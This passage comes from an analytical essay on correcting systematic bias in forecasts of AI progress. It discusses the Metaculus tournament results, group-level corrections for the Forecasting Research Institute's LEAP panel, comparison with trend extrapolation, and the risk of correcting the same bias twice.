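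The bias may not last, either. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, cites an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions from July 2021 that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. A correction based on those questions would have lowered forecasts just before the 2022 tournament, whose participants underestimated progress. In economics, Modeling Unforeseeable Future's *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* argues that they don't, because the economy changes in ways nobody can foresee. If so, the pattern Coibion and Gorodnichenko found could hold on average over several decades but still be a poor predictor of next year's errors.

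Over the next year or two, a small correction to the whole group's forecasts looks more practical for LEAP than weighting individual members. The correction draws on everyone's errors, so it doesn't require separating skilful members from lucky ones. Individual weights should become more useful as records get longer, particularly if they include a year in which AI progress falls short of expectations.

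Either method should have to be more accurate than a simple extrapolation of the recent trend. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about 1 standard deviation over a typical individual, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even the median was more accurate than extrapolation. If the same is true of a corrected LEAP forecast, users could get the same accuracy by extending the trend themselves.

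FRI would also need to keep its correction separate from members' forecasts. Members who read that the panel's forecasts are usually 10 points too low may raise their own by 10 points. If FRI then added its usual correction, it would correct for the same bias twice. Publishing the raw median beside the corrected one would let readers see when members had started to adjust their own forecasts.
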